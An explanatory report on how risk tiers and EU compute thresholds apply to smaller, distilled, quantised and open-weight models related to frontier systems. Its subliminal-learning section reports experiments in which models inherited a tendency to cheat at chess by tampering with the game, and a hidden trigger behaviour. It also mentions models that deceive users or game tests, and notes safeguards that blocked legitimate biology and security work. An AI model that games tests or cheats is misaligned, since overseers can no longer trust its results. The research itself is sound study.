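# Risk tiers for open-weight and smaller AI models that share architecture with frontier systems

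## What risk tiers are and what models can share

A risk tier is a class, set by a company or a law, that determines which tests, safeguards or legal duties apply to an AI model. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and security. Companies mostly sort their models by the harm someone could do with them, while governments have so far relied mainly on the amount of computation used in training. Sorting is harder when a model shares features with a far more capable system. Many smaller models, and many that anyone can download, share a design, a training method or even weights (the numbers learned in training) with such a system, so companies and governments have to decide whether its tier should also apply to them.

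OpenAI released such a pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. On at least one coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, Sol scores within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the risk ratings from OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Both models reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology and chemistry. For AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to speed up AI research, Astra reached High and Sol did not, a difference that can't be inferred from their shared name and version number.

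### The parts of a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function, often many billions of them, and training changes them in small steps until the model predicts its training text well. "Weights" usually means the same numbers, particularly when people are talking about a file that someone could copy, steal or publish. The architecture is the network's design, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Before training, the parameters are random, so the model produces gibberish however good its architecture is.

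An open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and change. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it requests. Engineers can make a derived model from an existing one by fine-tuning, quantisation or distillation. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher, which is usually stronger. "Model family" is a looser term for models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name and builds with related methods.

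It is often hard for outsiders to tell how closely the models in a family resemble each other. Anthropic (2026) summarizes each of its Claude models in its Transparency Hub. Under "Model architecture and training methodology", the entries for Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 consist of the same two sentences with the name changed, and they mention neither layers nor parameter counts. The three may well share an architecture, but the entries have too little detail to confirm it. Outsiders can inspect the design of an open-weight model by downloading it.

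### Six things a smaller model can share

People who worry that a small model "shares its architecture" with a frontier model often mean a closer connection than shared architecture. It helps to ask what passed from one model to the other.

Models that share only an architecture share a design. The smaller model usually has fewer or narrower layers of the same kind, and its weights come entirely from its own training run. A rival company can copy a published architecture without access to the original model.

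Models that share a training recipe and data have more in common than models that share only an architecture. The recipe covers the order of the training stages, the settings, and the methods that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Two models trained separately on the same data could both have learned anything the developer left in it, such as technical papers on pathogens, though a smaller model has less capacity to retain it.

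Systems are most closely related when they share weights, because they are then the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two products with the same underlying model. The company measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and concluded that Fable 5 would be similar because they share that model. A quantised copy is close to this case, since its parameters are the original ones after rounding.

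A student model trained on a teacher's outputs usually learns from text, and it can differ from the teacher in architecture, size and owner. Anthropic's summaries for all three of its 5.5 models list synthetic data generated by other models as training material, but do not name the models that generated it. A student can also be trained without the consent of the teacher's owner. OpenAI reported with GPT-6.2 that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, which thezvi welcomed.

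Two models share starting parameters when a developer makes one by further training the parameters of the other, which may be fully or only partly trained. This is easy to confuse with sharing weights, but the further training leaves the two models with different weights. Every fine-tuned model is made this way, as is a small model that an engineer makes by cutting layers out of a large one and retraining the rest. The two models are closely related after a brief fine-tune and presumably less so after a long one.

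Finally, models can share their developer's know-how, which includes code, unpublished techniques, and knowledge of which experiments failed. This know-how stays with the staff rather than in the model file, so examining the weights will not reveal all of it.

A small model in a commercial family probably has several of these ties at once, which is one reason people treat them as the same thing. But each can occur without most of the others. For example, a company that distils a rival's closed model from its answers may know nothing about that model's architecture.

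### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the standard kind of language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four.

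Take two models of the same design, both trained on 15 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 8 billion parameters: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The two models share an architecture and training data, but the larger one took almost nine times as much computation to train. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The larger model reaches 63% of that and the smaller one about 7%. With the same architecture and data, a model would reach the threshold at roughly 111 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. Architecture alone therefore does not determine whether a model falls above or below a compute threshold.

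The formula has gaps that matter for related models. It covers one training run, so if a model learned from a teacher's outputs, it leaves out the computation that went into the teacher. For "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of their parameters for each token, N should be the number in use, not the total.

### Company levels and legal classes

A company's risk tiers usually begin at a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stricter safeguards. Anthropic's earlier scheme used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes ASL-2 as the standard for the models of the time and ASL-3 as the standard for higher-risk capabilities, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models in the same family could be in different tiers. Anthropic's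 *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* put that small model under ASL-2, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were under ASL-3.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and stopped defining future levels by fixed lists of controls. The old labels survive as names for safeguards already in place, so Anthropic can still describe a new model as having "ASL-3 protections". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its other documents call CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known kinds of weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new kinds of weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model meets it if it can replace the rare experts, perhaps hundreds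 of people in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1 but not CB-2, though it acknowledged some uncertainty about CB-2.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical, and applies them separately to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The High threshold for biology and chemistry is close to CB-1. A model meets it if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Critical means a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and it requires safeguards during development as well as before release.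 According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was the first model the company rated Critical, for its hacking ability.

Legal classes, by contrast, start from training compute, which a developer can calculate before anyone has tested the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four further duties for the provider of such a model: evaluating it, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing it against digital and physical attack. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also asks these providers to define their own measurable, capability-based risk tiers in advance. California and New York set their threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, notes that the EU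 can also designate a model below its threshold based on the model's capabilities, a power that the two state laws do not explicitly provide.

Few people argue that compute by itself measures danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to keep the ability to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

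### What a higher tier costs

Meeting the requirements of a higher tier is expensive. For ASL-3, Anthropic runs classifiers that screen requests and answers, vets users who need exemptions from the classifiers, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and tightens security around the weights. Its plans, first published in October 2024, also include planting fake weight files as bait for intruders and sweeping the premises for surveillance equipment (Anthropic, 2026).

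OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Signs that Astra might be Critical were part of the reason for these steps, but OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

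Unnecessary restrictions also hurt users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded that limits on Astra's hacking skills would prevent some legitimate work on closing security holes. If a harmless small model gets similar restrictions because it is related to a dangerous one, biologists and security engineers lose a useful tool without making anyone safer. The burden is heaviest for small developers, and in its policy Anthropic asks regulators to spare them unnecessary compliance work.

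A tier that is too low causes a different harm. Anthropic blocked so much biology because skilled actors can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so a model with thin safeguards may help them without anyone noticing. The developer of a closed model can correct the mistake by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. The developer can't do this for released weights, because filters and monitoring on its servers don't apply to downloaded copies, fine-tuning can remove the model's own refusals, and the copies can't be recalled. Setting the tier too low is therefore worse for an open-weight model than for a closed one of equal ability, and the temptation to judge a model by related models is also strongest when its weights are open.

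If each model were tested thoroughly, its relationship to other models would matter much less. But tests cost money and can miss things, whereas a developer already knows how its own models are related. Does sharing something with a dangerous model show that a model is itself dangerous?

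## What each shared component says about a model's risk

A copy of a dangerous model's weights will have nearly all of that model's abilities, while a model that shares only its architecture may have none. For cases in between, researchers have mostly used ordinary tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Their results show how ability in general depends on what models share, but applying them to weapons or hacking requires a further inference.

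### Architecture

Almost every large language model is a variant of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an attention step lets the model draw on earlier words in the text, and a second step processes the result for each word. A toy model that writes children's stories and a frontier model that finds security holes can have the same kinds of layers. An assessor who knows only that a new model is a transformer therefore knows almost nothing about how dangerous it is.

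Even quite different architectures end up with similar abilities when they learn from the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each word. The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) to measure how a model's loss, or prediction error, on general text relates to its loss on test questions. The relation was almost identical for Llama and Mamba models trained on the same data, and it shifted substantially when the data changed. Two models that reach the same loss on the same data should therefore do about equally well on tests, whatever their architecture. The models trained for the study were small, at about 420 million parameters, and the result does not show how much computation each architecture needs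 to reach a given loss.

Architecture could matter more in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured compute-equivalent gains. A method that needs a tenth of the computation to match an older one has a gain of 10. They swapped the components of a small transformer one at a time, including its way of marking word positions and its method of adjusting parameters. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2, and all of them together gave less than 10. Replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer gave a far larger gain, which grew with scale. The gain was about 8 at one level of loss, 29 at a lower level, and by extrapolation about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017. The experiments used models with at most 30 million parameters, so the figures for large models are estimates.

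A shared architecture would be a warning sign if it contained an unpublished advance of that kind. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example was trained with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If a secret design made training ten times as efficient, the model would perform like an ordinary one trained with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than its 70-billion-parameter relative used. Anyone who judged the model by its size would badly underestimate it, and most people outside the developer would not know about the advance.

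### Training recipe and data

Unpublished efficiency gains do exist, though they seem to come from the whole recipe and not from the architecture alone. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separated the effect of training compute from everything else. Their test was MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and their formula was:

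log-odds of the score = constant + b × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term covers improvements that the whole field adopted. The developer term covers a company's lasting advantage, which could come from better data, fine-tuning, teacher models or engineering. The remainder covers what is specific to one model. Ten times as much computation raised the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model from 30% to about 49%.

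Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, while at the frontier, computation accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. A good training recipe therefore makes the most difference for small models, which people are inclined to approve with little scrutiny because of their size. Over the study period, the computation a major developer needed for a modest score (15% after correcting for guesses) fell about 50-fold.

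The same data are also a reason not to judge a model by its maker. After adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. However, a company's models are not all built the same way, so the spread within a single model family may well be smaller.

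Studies of families point that way. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) treats ability within a family as a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. Other families have lines of their own, because they turn computation into ability more or less efficiently. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, built a related formula for broad skills such as reasoning and instruction following:

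skill = a + b1 × log(s) + b2 × log(t) + b3 × log(s) × log(t)

Here s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. The three b values are the same for every family. Only a differs between families, and it reflects data quality, the later stages of training and anything else a family's models have in common. One tested model is enough to estimate a, and the formula then gives predictions for the family's other sizes.

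Knowing a model's family makes predictions of its benchmark scores much more accurate. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several formulas on models left out of the fitting, such as Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. The formula that used only training compute had an average error of 14.2 percentage points over twelve benchmarks. Adding a constant for each family cut the error to 4.8 points. On a set of logic and language puzzles, the error fell from 23.7 points to 6.2, but on hard mathematics problems it stayed at about 8.

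These researchers mostly wanted to predict large models from small ones. An assessor who starts from a dangerous large model has to predict in the other direction, and should expect the smaller model to score lower. With the average slope that Mertens and colleagues found, if a large model scores 80%, a sibling trained with a ninth of the computation should score about 65%. A shared recipe makes the size of the drop easier to predict, but it is no reason to expect the small model to match the large one.

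How much a model loses by being smaller also depends on the skill, and studies disagree about which skills suffer most. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning, which in their analysis includes mathematics, depends mainly on the number of parameters. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* ties mathematical skill more closely to the amount of training data. If the second finding is right, a smaller model trained on the same data would keep more of its family's mathematical ability than the earlier formula implies. A single downward adjustment for size is therefore unlikely to work for both biology and hacking.

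On difficult tasks, a smaller model can lack the larger model's ability entirely. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied Delphi, a series of open-weight models that follow one recipe at twelve training budgets. On school mathematics problems, the models scored near zero until the budget reached about 10^22 FLOP, and the largest, at 10^23 FLOP, scored 25.9%. A dangerous ability that scaled this way would be present in the largest model and undetectable in most of the smaller ones.

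However, a model may have some ability that a test doesn't detect. The researchers made the problems gradually easier, for example by showing the model a worked solution with some words hidden. Accuracy rose smoothly as they revealed more, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Fitting a curve to results from these easier versions as well as the original let the researchers predict the score of a family's largest model with a median error of 4.3 points instead of 21, across several families and tests. A zero on an unaided test is therefore good evidence that a novice would get little from the model, but a user who already knows part of the answer can supply it as a hint and may get more.

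### Copied and compressed weights

An exact copy of a model behaves the same way as the original, so there is nothing to predict. Quantisation rounds each parameter to one of 256 values at 8 bits, or one of 16 at 4 bits. Each rounding error is small, and a large network has enough redundancy that most of these errors have little effect.

The loss of accuracy at 8 bits is usually trivial. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports accuracy within 2.5% of the full-precision model in most cases. Results vary more at 4 bits, and larger models tend to lose less accuracy. Below 4 bits, the loss becomes noticeable. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), the most aggressive 3-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.3 on school mathematics problems, compared with 77.6 for the original and 74.1 for a less aggressive 3-bit version.

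Many dangerous uses would involve an agent, a model that uses software tools to work through many steps, where an early mistake could spoil everything after it. Findings on 4-bit agents are mixed. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports no detectable difference in final score in any of ten comparisons between 16-bit and 4-bit agents, but warns that the flat score hides damage. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 4-bit coding agents can keep their accuracy while changing how they reach solutions, use tools and fail. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1 to 3% on planning workflows and using tools but 10 to 15% on real-world applications.

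None of these losses is large enough to make a clearly dangerous model safe. A developer has good reason to give a quantised copy the same tier as the original unless the original barely crossed the capability threshold, in which case a new test could show whether the copy still crosses it. The compressed copy also runs on cheaper hardware, so more people may be able to misuse it.

In pruning, an engineer cuts out the parts of a large model that seem least useful and retrains the rest. How much of the model's ability survives depends on how much the engineer removed and how much retraining followed. A lightly pruned model is probably close to its parent, while a heavily pruned one may be more like an ordinary small model with a head start. An assessor therefore can't assume that a loss of ability measured in one pruned model applies to others. Developers can also make a nested model by training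 a large network so that a chosen part of it works by itself. Every parameter in the small model is also in the large one, but a dangerous ability may depend on the parts of the network that the small model lacks.

### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation comes in two main forms. In one, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In the other, it also sees the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. Probabilities carry much more information, because they show how the teacher ranked the words it did not choose. Training then reduces the distance between the two models' predictions, often measured as:

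D = sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

P and Q are the two models' probabilities for the same next token, and D is zero when they are equal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used an increasingly common variant in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every step.

A student model trained on a frontier model's outputs can gain skills that its own training compute would not have produced, so a low compute figure is weak evidence of low risk. The skills it gains depend largely on the training examples. A student can learn chemistry from a teacher's answers about chemistry, but a developer can leave those answers out.

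Removing examples of a skill from a teacher model's answers may not stop a student model from learning it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then had this teacher answer ordinary instructions, removed anything related to letter counting or spelling, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining 11,000 answers. The student's accuracy rose to 59.8%. In a slightly different version of the experiment, a control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

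The gain shrank on unfamiliar cases. The teacher had been trained on words with up to 10 occurrences of the letter. On words with 11 to 15, the student was right 11.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the original model. In a second experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task that no model could have seen in earlier training. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs, and those of a student trained on unrelated text explained 38%. The student's figure fell to 29% for inputs between the values used in training, and to 16% when the researchers wrote the numbers out as English words. The student had to be trained on the teacher's probabilities, because a student trained only on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but not how to predict them.

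These tasks are artificial, and commercial students learn from far larger and more varied data that often covers the skill directly. Still, if ordinary distillation behaves similarly, a student's benchmark score will make it look closer to its teacher than it is. Abilities that require improvising in new situations, such as building a weapon or breaking into an unfamiliar network, should transfer less completely than scores on familiar exam questions suggest. A dangerous teacher is a good reason to test the student, but the evidence is too limited to justify assigning the student its teacher's tier without a test.

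### Shared starting parameters

In both of those experiments, the teacher and student began as the same model. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning, found that this shared starting point was important. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format. They then train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat".

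The likely explanation is that training moved the teacher's parameters in a direction that corresponds to its love of cats, from a starting point it shares with the student. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its parameters move partly in the same direction, so it also acquires some of the preference. Training a model with different starting parameters on the same numbers does not move it in that direction.

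A student related to its teacher can pick up far more of the teacher's traits than an unrelated student does. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote one million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron, a model from another family, by training Nemotron on Qwen answers unrelated to letter counting. Nemotron's accuracy was 9.5%, against 9.8% without the training. It reached 80.9% when they taught it the task directly, so it was able to learn the skill.

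Tang and colleagues tested how the transfer of a preference depends on what teacher and student models share. They trained many students on number lists and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. With small models called Pythia, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and in those runs the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. The figures were 47% and 6 points when the two models had the same starting parameters but had read their training data in a different order, and 19% and less than 1 point when their starting parameters also differed. Some preference passed even between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture, so shared starting parameters are not necessary. They made the effect much stronger in Pythia but not in OLMo, where pairs with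 different training data had the same 37% rate with or without shared starting parameters. In both series, transfer was strongest when teacher and student came from the same trained model.

The advantage of a shared trained model is clear for number lists but less clear for other material. Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities and found no consistent advantage for students that matched their teacher. In the same setting, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is also possible when the training questions cover many subjects.

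Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. It is real, but a given student may show little of it. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on. It was also sensitive to wording. One Qwen student chose the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same background instructions as its training, but in only 12.9% without them, not far above the 8.9% it started from. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they adjusted all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model.

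This warning matters less for small siblings of a frontier model because two networks with different numbers and widths of layers cannot start from the same full set of parameters. Unless the developer made the small model by cutting down the large one, the pair does not meet the conditions under which number lists passed traits most strongly. Tang and colleagues also found that, when students learned from probabilities, their smallest Pythia model passed its preference to larger ones but acquired little from them. The warning applies much more to fine-tuned versions of one open-weight model, because they usually have the same size and starting point, and developers may train one on another's outputs.

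### Tendencies and capabilities

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program, while a tendency is something it is inclined to do with its capabilities, such as cheating when it can't win fairly. Most of the traits in these experiments are tendencies. Some are harmless, such as a fondness for cats, but others are more worrying. Dubiński and colleagues steered a Qwen model to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, then trained copies of the original model on number lists written by the steered one. These copies, called students, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original. In another test, they taught a model to answer in French whenever a prompt mentioned a woman's name. Students trained on that model's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts.

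Company tiers mostly begin at capability thresholds, so an inherited tendency would not by itself move a model into a higher tier. Letter counting is a capability, but the student could already do it badly, and it was the same size as its teacher. None of these experiments shows that unrelated data can give a much smaller model an advanced ability it lacked. A tendency to cheat probably takes up less of a network than expertise in virology, so a small model should inherit it more easily. Developers who find that a model deceives its users or games its tests should look for the same behavior in models derived from it, even those too weak to reach a high capability tier.

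A weakness found in one model can also exist in related models, so finding one is a reason to recheck the others.

### Computation at the time of use

A model's user can add to the abilities it gained in training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists longer reasoning, repeated attempts, and software that gives the model memory and tools as ways to do this. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might require only 10^24 with enough extra computation during use.

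Repeated attempts are the easiest to calculate. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of success per try has a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in nine tries and a 92% chance in fifty. The compute needed for each token grows with the number of parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model can make almost nine attempts with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one attempt of the same length. Maia Polo and colleagues combined the formula behind these percentages with their estimates of skill and accurately predicted how repeated attempts at mathematics problems would improve the results of three models they had not used to fit their skill formula.

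More tries barely help if the chance of success on each one is practically zero. An average score of 5% could mean a 5% chance on every problem or certain success on one problem in twenty, and in the second case repetition adds nothing. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack worked, but checking a biological protocol may take weeks in a laboratory, so extra tries probably close more of the gap between smaller and larger models in cybersecurity than in biology. The larger model can use extra computation too, and may keep its lead when both have the same computing budget.

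An assessor who gives a small model one short attempt at each task will underestimate what a determined user could do with it. Its score should come from tests that give it as much time, and as many tools and attempts, as such a user could.

| What the models share | What it predicts about the smaller or derived model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Almost nothing about dangerous ability, unless the design includes an unpublished gain in efficiency | Good for small research models; extrapolated for large ones |
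| Training recipe and data | Roughly how far its scores will fall below the larger model's | Good for ordinary benchmarks; indirect for dangerous abilities |
| Weights, after quantisation | Nearly the same abilities at 8 bits and usually at 4, with clearer losses at 3 | Good for final scores; mixed for agents |
| Some of the weights, after pruning or nesting | Some of the abilities, depending on how much is missing | Weak without a test of the particular model |
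| A teacher's outputs | More ability than its own training compute suggests, but probably less than the teacher has, especially on unfamiliar tasks | Moderate; the experiments are narrow |
| Starting parameters | A higher chance of inheriting the other model's tendencies if it trains on that model's outputs | Good that the effect exists; disputed how robust it is |

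## Training-compute thresholds and models derived from larger ones

Lawmakers who classify a model by its training compute have to decide how to count the compute used to train the models it was derived from. A distilled model benefits from its teacher's training, and a merged model benefits from the training of each of its parts. The European Union has detailed rules for these cases, while California and New York have short definitions that don't settle several of them.

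### How the EU classifies a model

The EU's AI Act sorts models in two steps. The first is to decide whether a model is general-purpose, meaning that it can do a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, explained how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Some models below that threshold also count, and some above it do not. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP.

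This first threshold measures training compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. The Commission based it on eight small models. One has only 600 million parameters but reached 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another is six times as large but stayed below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

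The assessor then asks whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It does if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test for these before a model exists, so the Act presumes them once cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must estimate the total to within 30% before the main training run starts. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.

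A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it has to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, for instance with benchmark results or a forecast based on smaller models. The Commission strongly advises it to include any other information that bears on capability, such as architecture, parameter count and training data. A provider can therefore use architecture as supporting evidence, but not as a reason by itself. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission holds that a model with good filters still poses the risk the filters are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

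What counts as "most advanced" changes as the leading models improve, so the presumption should be easier to rebut for a model just over the threshold when the leading models are far above it. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also move a model below 10^25 FLOP into the higher tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission's examples of the criteria are evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. Being derived from a larger model is not among the criteria in the Act, so the Commission would have to designate a student or a small sibling for what it can do or how widely people use it. Six months after designation,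 the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not alter the compute thresholds. The Commission had made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April experts and EU governments were pressing for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

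### What the EU counts

Under the general rule for the systemic-risk test, a provider counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines apply this rule to particular techniques.

| How the developer makes the model | Compute that counts | Compute that does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling a teacher into a new network | The student's own training, and the teacher's work in writing any training text that is not public | The teacher's training |
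| Starting from existing weights, as in pruning | The training behind those weights, and all further training | None specified |
| Merging the weights of several models | The training behind every model in the merger | None specified |
| Training on synthetic data | Generating the data, including discarded drafts, if the data are private | Generating data that anyone can access |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because it needed all of them to find the ten. Public synthetic data are exempt because a developer may be unable to tell them from other text on the internet. Providers can also leave out the compute used for safety tests, for training reward models (which score answers during training) and for experiments that only informed staff.

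Quantisation has no separate accounting rule. Every operation counts the same at any numerical precision, so training at lower precision doesn't reduce a developer's total. Rounding the parameters after training doesn't reduce it either, because the compute has already been used.

The merging rule can overstate what a model can do. If a company merges two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the result counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and falls under the presumption. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's research centre, points out that the capabilities of merged models do not grow in proportion to the combined compute. The provider could contest the presumption, but it would have to prove the model harmless.

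The difference between the first two rows of the table matters more for this subject. If a developer prunes its large model to make a small one, all of the large model's training compute counts towards the small model. None of it counts if the developer distils the large model instead, even though the two small models might be equally capable.

### When a derived model is a new model

The Commission treats a model as beginning with its main pre-training run and including everything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. A quantised version that a provider makes of its own systemic-risk model is therefore legally the same model. The provider does not have to classify it again, but has to keep assessing and reducing its risks.

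It is less clear whether a student is the same model as its teacher. The Commission lists distillation, quantisation and merging as techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A student with a large pre-training run of its own looks like a new model, while a cut-down copy of the teacher that the provider has briefly retrained on the teacher's answers looks like further work on the old one. The Commission presumably expects many students to be new models, since the accounting rules leave out the teacher's training. But it has not said where the boundary lies, and the answer could decide whether the systemic-risk duties apply to a small commercial model distilled from a frontier model.

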